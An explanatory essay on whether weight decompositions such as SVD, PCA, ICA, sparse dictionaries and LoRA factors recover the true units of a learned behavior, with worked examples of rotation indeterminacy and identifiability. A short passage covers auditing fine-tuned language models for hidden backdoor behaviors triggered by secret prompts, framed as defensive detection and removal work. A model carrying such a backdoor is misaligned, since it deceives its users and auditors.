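# When a weight decomposition recovers the real units of a learned behavior

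## What it means to recover the units of a behavior

Weight decomposition means writing a neural network's weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, to study or change what the network has learned. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings. Researchers hope that one term of the sum will account for one behavior, so that an engineer could delete that term and leave everything else alone. But the same matrix can be written as infinitely many different sums, and deleting a term from one sum is a different edit from deleting a term from another.

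### Components of a weight matrix

A neural network represents text or images as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model, for instance, keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word or word fragment in its input, and each layer computes new vectors from the old ones. The vectors that arise inside a running network are called its activations. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W, a grid of numbers (the weights) set during training, to produce the vector Wx. Between these multiplications, the network applies simple nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero.

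The simplest matrix that does anything at all is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. It is a component of W when it is one of the terms that add up to W. Multiplying an input x by it gives

(u vᵀ) x = (v · x) u,

where v · x is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The dot product measures how much of v the input contains, so v is the component's read direction. The output always lies along u, the write direction. Take v = (1, 1, 0) and u = (0, 2). The input (3, 1, 5) has a dot product of 4 with v, and the component adds (0, 8) to the output. The input (1, −1, 7) has a dot product of 0, and the component adds nothing.

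Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of components, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. Components are attractive things to delete because removing u₁v₁ᵀ changes the output on an input x by exactly −(v₁ · x) u₁, which is zero when x is perpendicular to v₁. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a network appears not to use some of its weights on any given input, for instance when those weights read directions that the activations do not contain. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the same work gives the example of the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which one should be able to remove from the weights without harm when the prompt is about something else.

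A unit of a behavior is a component, or a small group of components, that the network uses for that behavior and can lose without changing its other behaviors. The definition allows groups because some operations need more than one component. For example, rotating a vector by 45 degrees within a plane takes two components, because the result can point in any direction in the plane and a single component always writes along the same line.

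### What the methods take in and return

Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes only a weight matrix as input, so its result doesn't depend on the text or images the network processes. It returns components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The read directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the write directions uᵢ, and every direction has length one. The singular value σᵢ gives the strength of each component. SVD orders the components from strongest to weakest, and their number is at most the smaller dimension of the matrix.

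Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a large set of vectors, such as one layer's activations on a million words of text. It subtracts their average and returns the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. These are directions in the space of activations, so PCA by itself does not decompose W, but its directions can be used to do so. If there are as many directions p₁, p₂, … as the space has dimensions, then every input is the sum of its parts along them, and W = (Wp₁)p₁ᵀ + (Wp₂)p₂ᵀ + …, which is a sum of components with the p's as read directions.

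Independent component analysis (ICA) takes the same kind of data and looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, meaning that one coefficient's value carries no information about the others. Its classic use is separating mixed signals. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example in which ICA recovers four sources from four measured signals, each a mixture of those sources. Applied to a language model's activations, the version in *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) returns a reading map, which turns an activation into one score per direction, and a writing map, which turns the scores back into an activation. The two maps generally contain different directions, because ICA does not require the directions to be perpendicular.

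A dictionary is a set of directions, and each data point uses only a few of them. Dictionary learning takes in vectors h and returns a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and a list of coefficients z for each vector, such that h ≈ Dz and most entries of z are zero. Dictionaries often have more directions than the space has dimensions because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

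A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a dictionary. Its encoder takes in an activation and computes the coefficients in one pass, and its decoder multiplies them by the dictionary to rebuild the activation. The network is trained to rebuild activations accurately with few nonzero coefficients. In one common design, the user fixes the number of nonzero coefficients, usually between 32 and 150. Older methods run a new search for each vector's coefficients, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this does not scale to modern language models. After training, a person or another model looks at the inputs on which a given coefficient is large and writes down what they have in common.

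PCA, ICA and dictionaries describe a network's activations, while SVD describes its weights without using the activations. Parameter decomposition, the approach of Bushnaq and colleagues, splits the weights according to which of them are needed to process each input.

### The weight difference and the hope of deleting a behavior

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. For each layer, the weight difference is ΔW = W_after − W_before. For a given activation a, the layer's output changes by ΔW a. Everything learned during fine-tuning must therefore be contained in these differences across all the layers.

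The crudest way to use the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and the original is to subtract all of it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) called this difference a task vector and proposed negating it. According to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), researchers have since used the subtraction against toxic and untruthful output, social bias and hallucination (presenting invented statements as fact). But subtracting the full difference from the fine-tuned model restores the original model, which also removes whatever the fine-tuning did well.

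Backdoors show why someone might want a finer tool. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe an auditor whose suspect model came from a stranger but who can often compare it with a public base model to see what changed. The training data is usually not public. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B available for download in July 2025. They apply SVD to the weight difference and propose that its strongest components correspond to newly acquired behaviors.

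If that correspondence were one to one, a removal edit (a change to the weights meant to delete one behavior and leave the rest intact) would amount to subtracting one or a few components of ΔW. Any change on inputs unrelated to the behavior would be an off-target effect. The correspondence is a strong assumption, partly because a weight difference reflects the base model as well as what the fine-tune learned. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever their training data, because those directions are a property of the base model.

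### Identifiability

If someone adds two numbers and reports only that the sum is 10, the numbers could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100. They are not identifiable from their sum because it doesn't contain enough information to determine them, so a more precise measurement or a better algorithm would not help. If we also know that their product is 21, the numbers must be 3 and 7, although we still can't tell which came first.

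In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any estimation method. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 2 from μ = 2, σ = 4. Someone who fitted this model and interpreted the value of μ would be interpreting an accident of the fitting procedure. The worry is that the units found by a weight decomposition could be accidents of the same kind.

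Some ambiguity in a decomposition is harmless because each component is still the same matrix, so deleting it is still the same edit. The components can come in any order without changing their sum. Flipping the sign of both vectors in a component changes nothing, since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, and neither does doubling u while halving v. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a dictionary has similar freedom, since the order of its columns is arbitrary and a column can grow if its coefficient shrinks to match. Researchers therefore usually ask a method to recover directions only "up to permutation, sign, and scale", as Shi and colleagues put it. Rotation indeterminacy, the freedom to mix components while their sum stays fixed, is not harmless, because the mixed components are different matrices and deleting one of them has a different effect.

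### Four claims about a part

People who call a component the unit of a behavior may be claiming any of four things. The first is that the component is interpretable, meaning a person can say in words what it responds to. The second is that it is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behavior. The third is that it comes from the only decomposition that meets the stated requirements. The fourth is that deleting it removes the behavior and leaves other behaviors intact. People often wrongly treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next.

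A component can be easy to interpret and still have no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a tiny network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its hidden layer computes three values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies i + j + k and ignores the other two. The component that computes i + j has an obvious meaning, and a probe (a simple model trained to predict some property from activations) would read i + j from the hidden layer without error, but deleting that component leaves every answer unchanged. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computations use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which activations in image models drive the answer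 although probes recover little from them.

A decomposition into causally relevant parts need not be unique. For example, a layer with a single weight of 5 can be split into 2 + 3. Deleting the 2 lowers the output from 5x to 3x, so the 2 is causally relevant, but so are both parts of 1 + 4. Trained networks provide less trivial examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to tell whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. They searched its subnetworks exhaustively and found 85 that can each perform the whole task on their own.

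Méloux and colleagues allow that this may not matter if an explanation only needs to predict behavior or help control it. That seems right for prediction, but it is harder to accept for deletion, because rival decompositions lead to different edits, and knowing that each part has some effect is not enough to choose among them.

Even a unique component may be unsafe to delete. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and returns their sum. Its matrix is the single row (1, 1), so SVD returns one component with read direction (1, 1), unique up to sign. Suppose also that the first number is large only when the prompt contains a backdoor trigger, and the second only when the user asks a medical question. Deleting the component removes the response to both. Splitting the matrix into (1, 0) + (0, 1) would make it possible to remove only the backdoor response, but SVD excludes this split because the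 two pieces share a write direction. The component is unique only because of SVD's constraints, which are unsuitable for this edit.

Deletion can also fail by removing too little. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts can partially compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. But a deletion can be safe even without a unique decomposition. If the whole weight of 5 in the earlier example served one unwanted behavior and nothing else, researchers could delete all of it without knowing whether it was 2 + 3 or 1 + 4.

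A method recovers the units of a behavior when it returns the components that the network uses for that behavior, rather than components created by the method. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of components in infinitely many ways, so we cannot tell from the matrix alone which components the network uses. Every method therefore makes a further assumption: that the directions are perpendicular, that training has left some directions unlike the rest, that coefficients are independent, that few of them are active at once, or that each input needs only a few components. Each of these assumptions can, under the right conditions, narrow the possible sums to one. Whether that sum is worth using depends on whether the assumption is true of the trained network.

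## Why a weight matrix does not determine its own parts

Suppose a weight matrix is the sum of r components, W = a₁b₁ᵀ + … + aᵣbᵣᵀ. Put the write directions side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and the read directions as the columns of a matrix B. The sum is then a single product, W = A Bᵀ. Now take any invertible r × r matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, undoes. Multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing, so the pair can go in the middle of the product:

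W = A R R⁻¹ Bᵀ = (A R)(B R⁻ᵀ)ᵀ,

where R⁻ᵀ is R⁻¹ with its rows and columns exchanged. The columns of A R are new write directions, each a mixture of the old ones. The columns of B R⁻ᵀ are new read directions, mixed in a way that compensates exactly. This is rotation indeterminacy, although R can also stretch and skew.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that the components stay the same, apart from their order, only if R just reorders and rescales the columns. Every other R gives a different set of possible deletions. With 16 components, R has 256 entries, and rescaling accounts for 16 of them, which leaves 240 free.

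*RBLA+* (Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how much the error from dropping a component can depend on how the matrix is split. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has an obvious split into a component with a single entry of 2 and a component with a single entry of 1. Dropping the second component leaves an error of 1, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The same matrix is also the sum of a component with rows (−2, 2) and (−2, 2) and a component with rows (4, −2) and (2, −1). Dropping the second component of this split leaves an error of 5. The error can exceed the norm of the whole matrix, which is only about 2.2, because the two components mostly cancel when added.

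Kim shows that a suitable R can give a chosen component any size from the smallest nonzero singular value of W upwards. Deleting "component 3" can therefore be an arbitrarily large edit, even though R leaves W unchanged. That is the worst case, and the variation was much smaller when Kim factored the final layers of seven trained text classifiers and mixed the factors without changing any prediction. The average effect of deleting one component changed by a factor of between 0.91 and 1.53, which is still enough to disturb a ranking.

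*LoRA-Muon*, a 2026 paper on training methods, uses the same A and B and proves that mixing by any R leaves the space spanned by each factor's columns unchanged, provided that neither factor has redundant columns. So W determines the space its components write to and the space they read from. Each space is a block, a subspace that holds several components, and W does not determine the individual directions inside it.

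### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, produces a weight difference that is already split into components, but these need not be separate things the model has learned. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the weight difference, ΔW = A Bᵀ. (Papers on LoRA usually swap the letters and write BA.) Each matrix has r columns, and each pair of matching columns gives one component. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the weight difference is a sum of 16 components.

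The network uses only the product ABᵀ, so inserting an invertible matrix R and its inverse between the factors changes nothing. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) therefore defines a LoRA update as the whole class of factor pairs (A R, B R⁻ᵀ), for every invertible R, rather than as a single pair. This ambiguity goes unnoticed when one computer trains the adapter, but it matters when several computers train adapters and a server averages their factors. If one computer sends u and v and another sends −u and −v, both have learned the same update, uvᵀ, but the averaged factors are both zero.

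Kim tested how far one can trust rankings of an adapter's components, using three adapters trained to judge the sentiment of a sentence and three trained to recognize paraphrases. The ranking used gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error changes as each weight changes. Kim rescaled the factors without changing any prediction and ranked the components again. Only 5 of the original top 12 stayed in the top 12 in the median sentiment adapter, and only 4 in the median paraphrase adapter. Because the rescaling left every component uvᵀ intact, this is evidence only against the ranking. The practical effect was small. Deleting the lowest-ranked quarter under one scaling or the other changed accuracy by a median of 0.34 percentage points for sentiment and not at all for paraphrases.

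The factors a particular training run produces need not be arbitrary. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) accepts that scores for single components mean something only if training breaks the symmetry between factor pairs, and describes a training method designed to break it. On two adapters, adding components in the order the method gave them captured ΔW much faster than adding them in random order, and nearly as fast as the SVD order, which is the best possible. However, the comparison measured only how much of ΔW each component accounts for, and a component can account for a lot of ΔW while serving several behaviors.

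### Factor rotation

Psychologists ran into the same indeterminacy in the 1930s. Factor analysis tries to explain many measurements by a few hidden quantities, called factors. For example, it might explain students' marks on a hundred exam questions by their verbal and mathematical ability. The classical model is

x = A s + n,

where x holds a student's marks, s the student's factors and n random noise. The entries of A, called loadings, give the contribution of each factor to each mark. The model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, have a variance of one, and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

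If R is a rotation, replacing A with A R and s with Rᵀs leaves the marks unchanged, and the new factors are still uncorrelated and Gaussian with a variance of one. The assumptions narrow R from any invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection, but they don't determine which one. Verbal and mathematical ability fit the marks exactly as well as "general ability" and "verbal minus mathematical ability", which are the same two factors turned by 45 degrees. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the problem by counting covariances, which measure how each pair of variables varies together. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its average and its covariances. With n variables there are about n²/2 covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of a square A.

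Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, tell the history. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero loadings in each row, so that each exam question depends on few abilities. Thurstone called this "simple structure" and recalled that it met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1956 Anderson and Rubin made the objection precise by proving that, with Gaussian factors, every rotation fits equally well. Two years later Henry Kaiser published varimax, which is still the most popular way to choose a rotation. Given a matrix U with n rows and with perpendicular columns of length one, varimax finds the rotation R that maximizes

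Σₗ [ (1/n) Σᵢ (UR)ᵢₗ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ (UR)ᵢₗ² )² ].

The bracket is the variance of the squared entries in column l, which is large when the column has a few large entries and many near zero. For instance, the row (1, 0) adds 1 to the sum of fourth powers, but rotating it by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) reduces its contribution to 0.5.

Varimax always returns an answer, so getting one is no evidence that the answer is right. Thurstone knew this and plotted the factors against each other in pairs. Streaks of points running out from the center are a reason to align the axes with them, while an evenly filled disc gives no reason to prefer any particular axes. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table of the words used in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax rotated the axes to match them. They also prove that varimax recovers the true factors, given enough data, if the factors are independent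 and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. This is consistent with Anderson and Rubin's result, which concerns Gaussian factors. The way around that result is to assume non-Gaussian factors, as ICA does.

Even then the recovery may be only approximate. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that varimax and many similar criteria can move away from the true loadings even when they start from them. The shift depends only on the true loadings, which are unknown, so the data cannot be used to correct it. For varimax, the shift shrinks as the number of measured variables grows, under certain assumptions about the loadings. Similarly, an engineer who uses such a criterion to rotate the components of a weight matrix gets one rotation, but needs some other reason to believe it is the right one.

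### What SVD and PCA add

SVD narrows the choice by requiring perpendicular directions. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* builds it up one direction at a time. Let v₁ be the input of length one for which W gives the longest output. Let v₂ be the input of length one, perpendicular to v₁, for which the output is longest, and continue until only inputs with an output of zero remain. The lengths of the outputs are the singular values. The outputs are also perpendicular, even though the construction doesn't require it. If Wv₁ and Wv₂ were not perpendicular, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would give a longer output, so v₁ would not be the input with the longest output.

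SVD depends only on W, so any two factor pairs with product W have the same SVD, up to the ambiguities of SVD itself. *W2T* (2026) makes this point for LoRA. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the sum of the k strongest singular components is as close to W in the Frobenius norm as any sum of k components can be, which makes SVD the right tool for compression. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with updates of 16 components, keeping the first 8 components of randomly rotated factors typically left an error larger than SVD's by about half the norm of the whole update.

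Closeness to W is a different goal from separating behaviors, though, and it is only the requirement of perpendicular directions, combined with differences in strength, that makes SVD unique. To see how, take two singular components and turn both pairs of directions by the same angle θ:

u₁′ = cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂,  u₂′ = −sin θ u₁ + cos θ u₂,

and likewise for v₁ and v₂. The new directions are still perpendicular. When we multiply out σ₁u₁′v₁′ᵀ + σ₂u₂′v₂′ᵀ and subtract the original two components, what remains is σ₁ − σ₂ times a matrix that depends only on θ and the old directions. If σ₁ and σ₂ differ, the new sum is wrong unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only flips signs or, at odd multiples, also requires swapping the two strengths. If they are equal, the new sum is right for every θ. So SVD is unique up to sign when all the nonzero singular values differ, and any that coincide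 leave a block that one can rotate freely.

PCA has the same weakness, with variances in place of singular values. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, compare an elliptical cloud of points with a circular one. PCA finds the ellipse's longest axis, but the circle has no longest axis, so every pair of perpendicular axes describes it equally well. A square cloud has distinct sides, but PCA cannot find them because the variance is also equal in all directions. Kanavati and colleagues add that a linear autoencoder, a network trained to squeeze data through a few numbers and rebuild it, finds the same subspace as PCA but not the axes within it, because accurate reconstruction alone determines only the subspace.

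Running the software twice will not reveal the problem. Computed variances are rarely exactly equal, so a program may return the same arbitrary rotation each time, as Kanavati and colleagues note. The directions then repeat because of the program and its rounding.

### When singular values are close

The singular values of a trained matrix are rarely exactly equal either, but they are often close, and then SVD is unique and fragile. Davis and Kahan (1970) worked out how far the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can turn when the matrix changes a little, and Wedin (1972) did the same for singular vectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that depends only on the gaps in the original matrix. Let E be the change to W, and let ε be the largest singular value of E. The angle φ between the read direction vⱼ and its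 counterpart after the change satisfies

sin φ ≤ 2 (2σ₁ + ε) ε / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²),

and the same bound holds for write directions. The denominator is the gap between σⱼ² and its nearest neighbor. (For j = 1 only the gap below counts.) As the gap shrinks the bound grows, and once it exceeds 1 it is no restriction at all, since no sine is larger than 1.

For a block of d neighboring directions, the last ε in the numerator becomes at most √d ε, and the denominator contains only the gaps at the block's edges. So the individual directions in a block can be unstable while the subspace they span barely changes.

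Suppose W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01, 1.00 and 0.1. Adding 0.05 to the two off-diagonal entries that link the first two directions turns those directions by 42 degrees, almost halfway to swapping them. The plane that contains them doesn't move, and the theorem guarantees that no change with ε = 0.05 could tilt it by more than about 17 degrees. If the first two entries were 2 and 1, the same addition would turn the directions by only 3 degrees.

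A few more training steps, or a slightly different training set, could easily change a weight difference by this much. If an engineer deletes a single component from a closely spaced group, the effect may therefore depend heavily on exactly when training stopped or which examples were used. Deleting the whole group is more reproducible, but it is only safe if everything in the group serves the unwanted behavior.

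### Two behaviors in one matrix

A large gap between singular values makes SVD stable. It doesn't make it right, as a matrix with two behaviors and only four entries is enough to show. Let the write directions be a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and the read directions b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then

W = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ

has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Output along a₁ is behavior 1, and output along a₂ is behavior 2.

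The input d₁ = (1, −0.75) triggers only behavior 1. Its dot product with b₁ is 1 and with b₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the output is (1, 0). The input d₂ = (0, 1.25) has dot products of 0 and 1, so it triggers only behavior 2, with output (0, 1). The component for behavior 1 reads b₁, but d₁ points in a different direction because an input that triggers only this component must be perpendicular to b₂.

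We want to remove behavior 1. A perfect edit would give (0, 0) on d₁ and leave (0, 1) on d₂.

Start with SVD. The singular values are 1.265 and 0.632, a ratio of two to one, so the decomposition is unique up to sign and fairly stable. The top read direction is (0.894, 0.447), exactly midway between b₁ and b₂, and the top write direction is (0.707, 0.707), midway between a₁ and a₂. Multiplying out confirms that

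W = ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂)ᵀ + ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)ᵀ,

and these are the two singular components. They are perpendicular because b₁ and b₂ have the same length, which makes their sum and difference perpendicular, and the same goes for a₁ and a₂. In terms of the first formula in this section, SVD has applied an R that mixes the two behaviors in equal parts. Deleting the top component leaves ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)ᵀ, so the output on d₁ becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the output on d₂ becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Half of behavior 1 survives, half of behavior 2 is gone, and each input now produces some of the other behavior in reverse. Deleting the weaker component instead would give (0.5, 0.5) on both inputs, which makes them indistinguishable.

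Another natural approach is to project out the input that triggers the behavior, which means removing every input's part along d₁ before applying W. This works on d₁, where the output becomes (0, 0). But d₂ is not perpendicular to d₁. Its part along d₁ is −0.6 d₁, so the projection turns d₂ into d₂ + 0.6 d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and the output on d₂ becomes (0.6, 1). Behavior 2 is intact, but its trigger now also produces behavior 1 at 60 percent of full strength. A test using only d₁ would miss this off-target effect.

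Finally, subtract a₁b₁ᵀ. The remaining matrix is a₂b₂ᵀ, and it gives (0, 0) on d₁ and (0, 1) on d₂.

| Edit | Output on d₁ | Output on d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Delete the top singular component | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Project d₁ out of the inputs | (0, 0) | (0.6, 1) |
| Subtract a₁b₁ᵀ | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The projection fails because its read direction is wrong, although its write direction is correct. It subtracts a₁ times (0.64, −0.48), which is a rescaled d₁, from the weights, when it should subtract a₁ times b₁.

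Identifying the last edit requires knowing the two inputs as well as the four entries of W. Because d₁ and d₂ point in different directions in a plane, a matrix's outputs on them determine the whole matrix, and only one matrix gives (0, 0) on d₁ and (0, 1) on d₂. If the two behaviors had instead been triggered by inputs along the two singular read directions, (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894), deleting the top singular component would have removed one behavior completely and left the other unchanged. The same W can therefore require different edits for different inputs.

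The strengths of the singular components are also misleading here. Both behaviors are equally strong, but the singular values are √(1 + 0.6) and √(1 − 0.6). They differ because the read directions b₁ and b₂ overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Reducing this overlap without eliminating it does not separate the behaviors. With a dot product of 0.01, the singular values are 1.005 and 0.995, and the singular components are still equal mixtures of the two behaviors.

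With no overlap, b₂ is (0, 1) and W is the identity matrix. The true components now meet SVD's perpendicularity requirements, so a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ is a valid SVD. But both singular values are 1, so every rotation of it is also a valid SVD. If q₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and q₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ), then W = q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ for any θ. The inputs that trigger the behaviors are now (1, 0) and (0, 1). Deleting q₁q₁ᵀ leaves an output of (sin²θ, −sin θ cos θ) on the first input. At θ = 0 the edit is perfect, at 45 degrees the output is (0.5, −0.5) again, and at 90 degrees the edit removes behavior 2 and leaves behavior 1 untouched. A program would probably return θ = 0, because the identity matrix is already diagonal in the coordinates we happened to use.

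## What makes one basis special in a trained network

The identity matrix acts the same way in every direction, so it provides no grounds for preferring one θ to another. But in a network, the operations around a weight matrix may affect some directions differently from others. When the architecture, the training or the data singles out a set of directions, they form a privileged basis, and rotating them changes something measurable. We can find where the architecture provides such a basis by checking which changes to the weights leave the network's function the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call these changes parameter symmetries and list them for the common types of layer.

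### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

A simple hidden layer computes W₂ σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function that acts separately on each entry of W₁x, and each entry belongs to one neuron. Row i of W₁ is the read direction of neuron i, and column i of W₂ is its write direction. If there were no σ, we could insert any invertible matrix R and its inverse between W₂ and W₁, and the output would stay the same. With σ between R and its inverse, they usually don't cancel. Suppose σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the neurons receive (1, −1). The result is (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

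Reordering the neurons still leaves the network's function unchanged. So does multiplying a ReLU neuron's read direction by a positive number and dividing its write direction by the same number, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) when c is positive. For neurons that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, we can instead flip the signs of both the read and write directions. None of these changes alters the effect of deleting a neuron, so the neurons are a privileged basis.

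The SVD of W₁ by itself does depend on the rescaling, however. Let W₁ be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the two-behavior example. Its top singular read direction lies 27 degrees from the first axis. Doubling the first row, and halving the first column of W₂ to compensate, changes no output of the ReLU network but moves the top read direction to 7 degrees from the axis.

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It computes a query vector at one position and a key vector at another, and their dot product sets how much information flows between the two. With query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the dot product for inputs x and y is xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y. This depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so inserting any invertible matrix R and its inverse between the factors changes nothing, as in a LoRA adapter. The same holds for the value matrix, which computes the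 information to be moved, and the output matrix, which writes it. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that for almost all weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve an attention layer's function.

Many current language models also use rotary position encoding, which leaves much less freedom between queries and keys. It divides the query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own speed as position in the text advances. The product becomes W_Q Θ W_Kᵀ, where the rotation Θ depends on the distance between the two positions. R and its inverse now cancel only if R commutes with Θ. Tran and colleagues prove that R can then only rotate and rescale within each pair. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters between queries and keys from 16,384 to 128.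 Rotary encoding thus singles out 64 planes, each of them a block, but no direction inside a plane. It does not reduce the freedom between values and outputs, although *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that heads which share one set of values must also share one rotation.

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. If every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by a rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, each layer receives the same numbers as before. Any invertible matrix and its inverse would also work if the model did not normalize the stream. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotations preserve length, so the symmetry survives normalization, and *ARO* (2026) describes it as a rotational symmetry across all layers at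 once. SVD still works under this symmetry because the singular directions rotate with the weights, so deleting the top component is the same edit. But the architecture gives no reason to expect that a single coordinate of the stream means anything.

### Recovering the weights from the function

If two networks compute the same function, must their weights be related by one of these symmetries? Sussmann proved in 1992 that the answer is yes for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, give an elementary proof. Such a network computes

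u(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ · x + bₙ) + s.

The theorem requires the network to be irreducible: every wᵢ and every aᵢ is nonzero, and no two neurons have the same wᵢ and bᵢ up to a common sign. If two irreducible networks agree on even a small open region of inputs, they have the same number of neurons and the same weights, apart from order and signs. The proof relies on the linear independence of tanh functions whose w and b differ by more than a common sign, so a weighted sum of these functions is zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero. Subtracting one network from the other gives a sum equal to zero, so every neuron in the first must cancel against a neuron in the second. An irreducible network with three neurons has exactly 48 equivalent settings of its weights (six orders times eight choices of sign).

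Bioli and colleagues also show that if networks of the same size approximate an irreducible network's function ever more closely, their weights stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's theorem, this implies that the weights approach those of the irreducible network, up to order and signs, but the result gives no rate of convergence. Fefferman extended exact recovery to tanh networks with many layers, under structural conditions that *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later relaxed.

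Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study neurons that raise their input to a power r. Their running example has three inputs, two neurons that square their input, and two outputs. If the squaring were absent, any invertible 2 × 2 matrix could go between the layers. With it, the weights are unique up to order and scale whenever W₂ is invertible and the two rows of W₁ point in different directions. The reason is that the function now corresponds to a three-way array of numbers instead of a matrix, and a three-way array often has only one decomposition into rank-one parts. For d₀ inputs, d₁ neurons and d₂ outputs (at least two inputs and two neurons), almost all weights are unique in this sense if

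r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1),

which gives r ≥ 2 in the example. For deeper networks, Usevich and colleagues prove that it is enough to check each pair of neighboring layers, with the number of inputs to each pair reduced to the narrowest width so far. The guarantee is then slightly weaker, since a finite number of different solutions may remain.

The function a ReLU network computes does not always determine its weights, even up to reordering and rescaling. A ReLU neuron that never switches on contributes nothing, so many different weights for it give the same function. Zhao and colleagues report that when layers do not get wider with depth, a sizable set of weights has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, but other weights do. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite Probes Suffice* that for any finite list of test inputs, two ReLU networks with three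 neurons each can agree on the whole list and still compute different functions, because a network can produce a narrow bump that fits between the tests. With smooth activation functions such as tanh, 2q + 1 randomly chosen inputs are enough to determine the function of a network with q weights.

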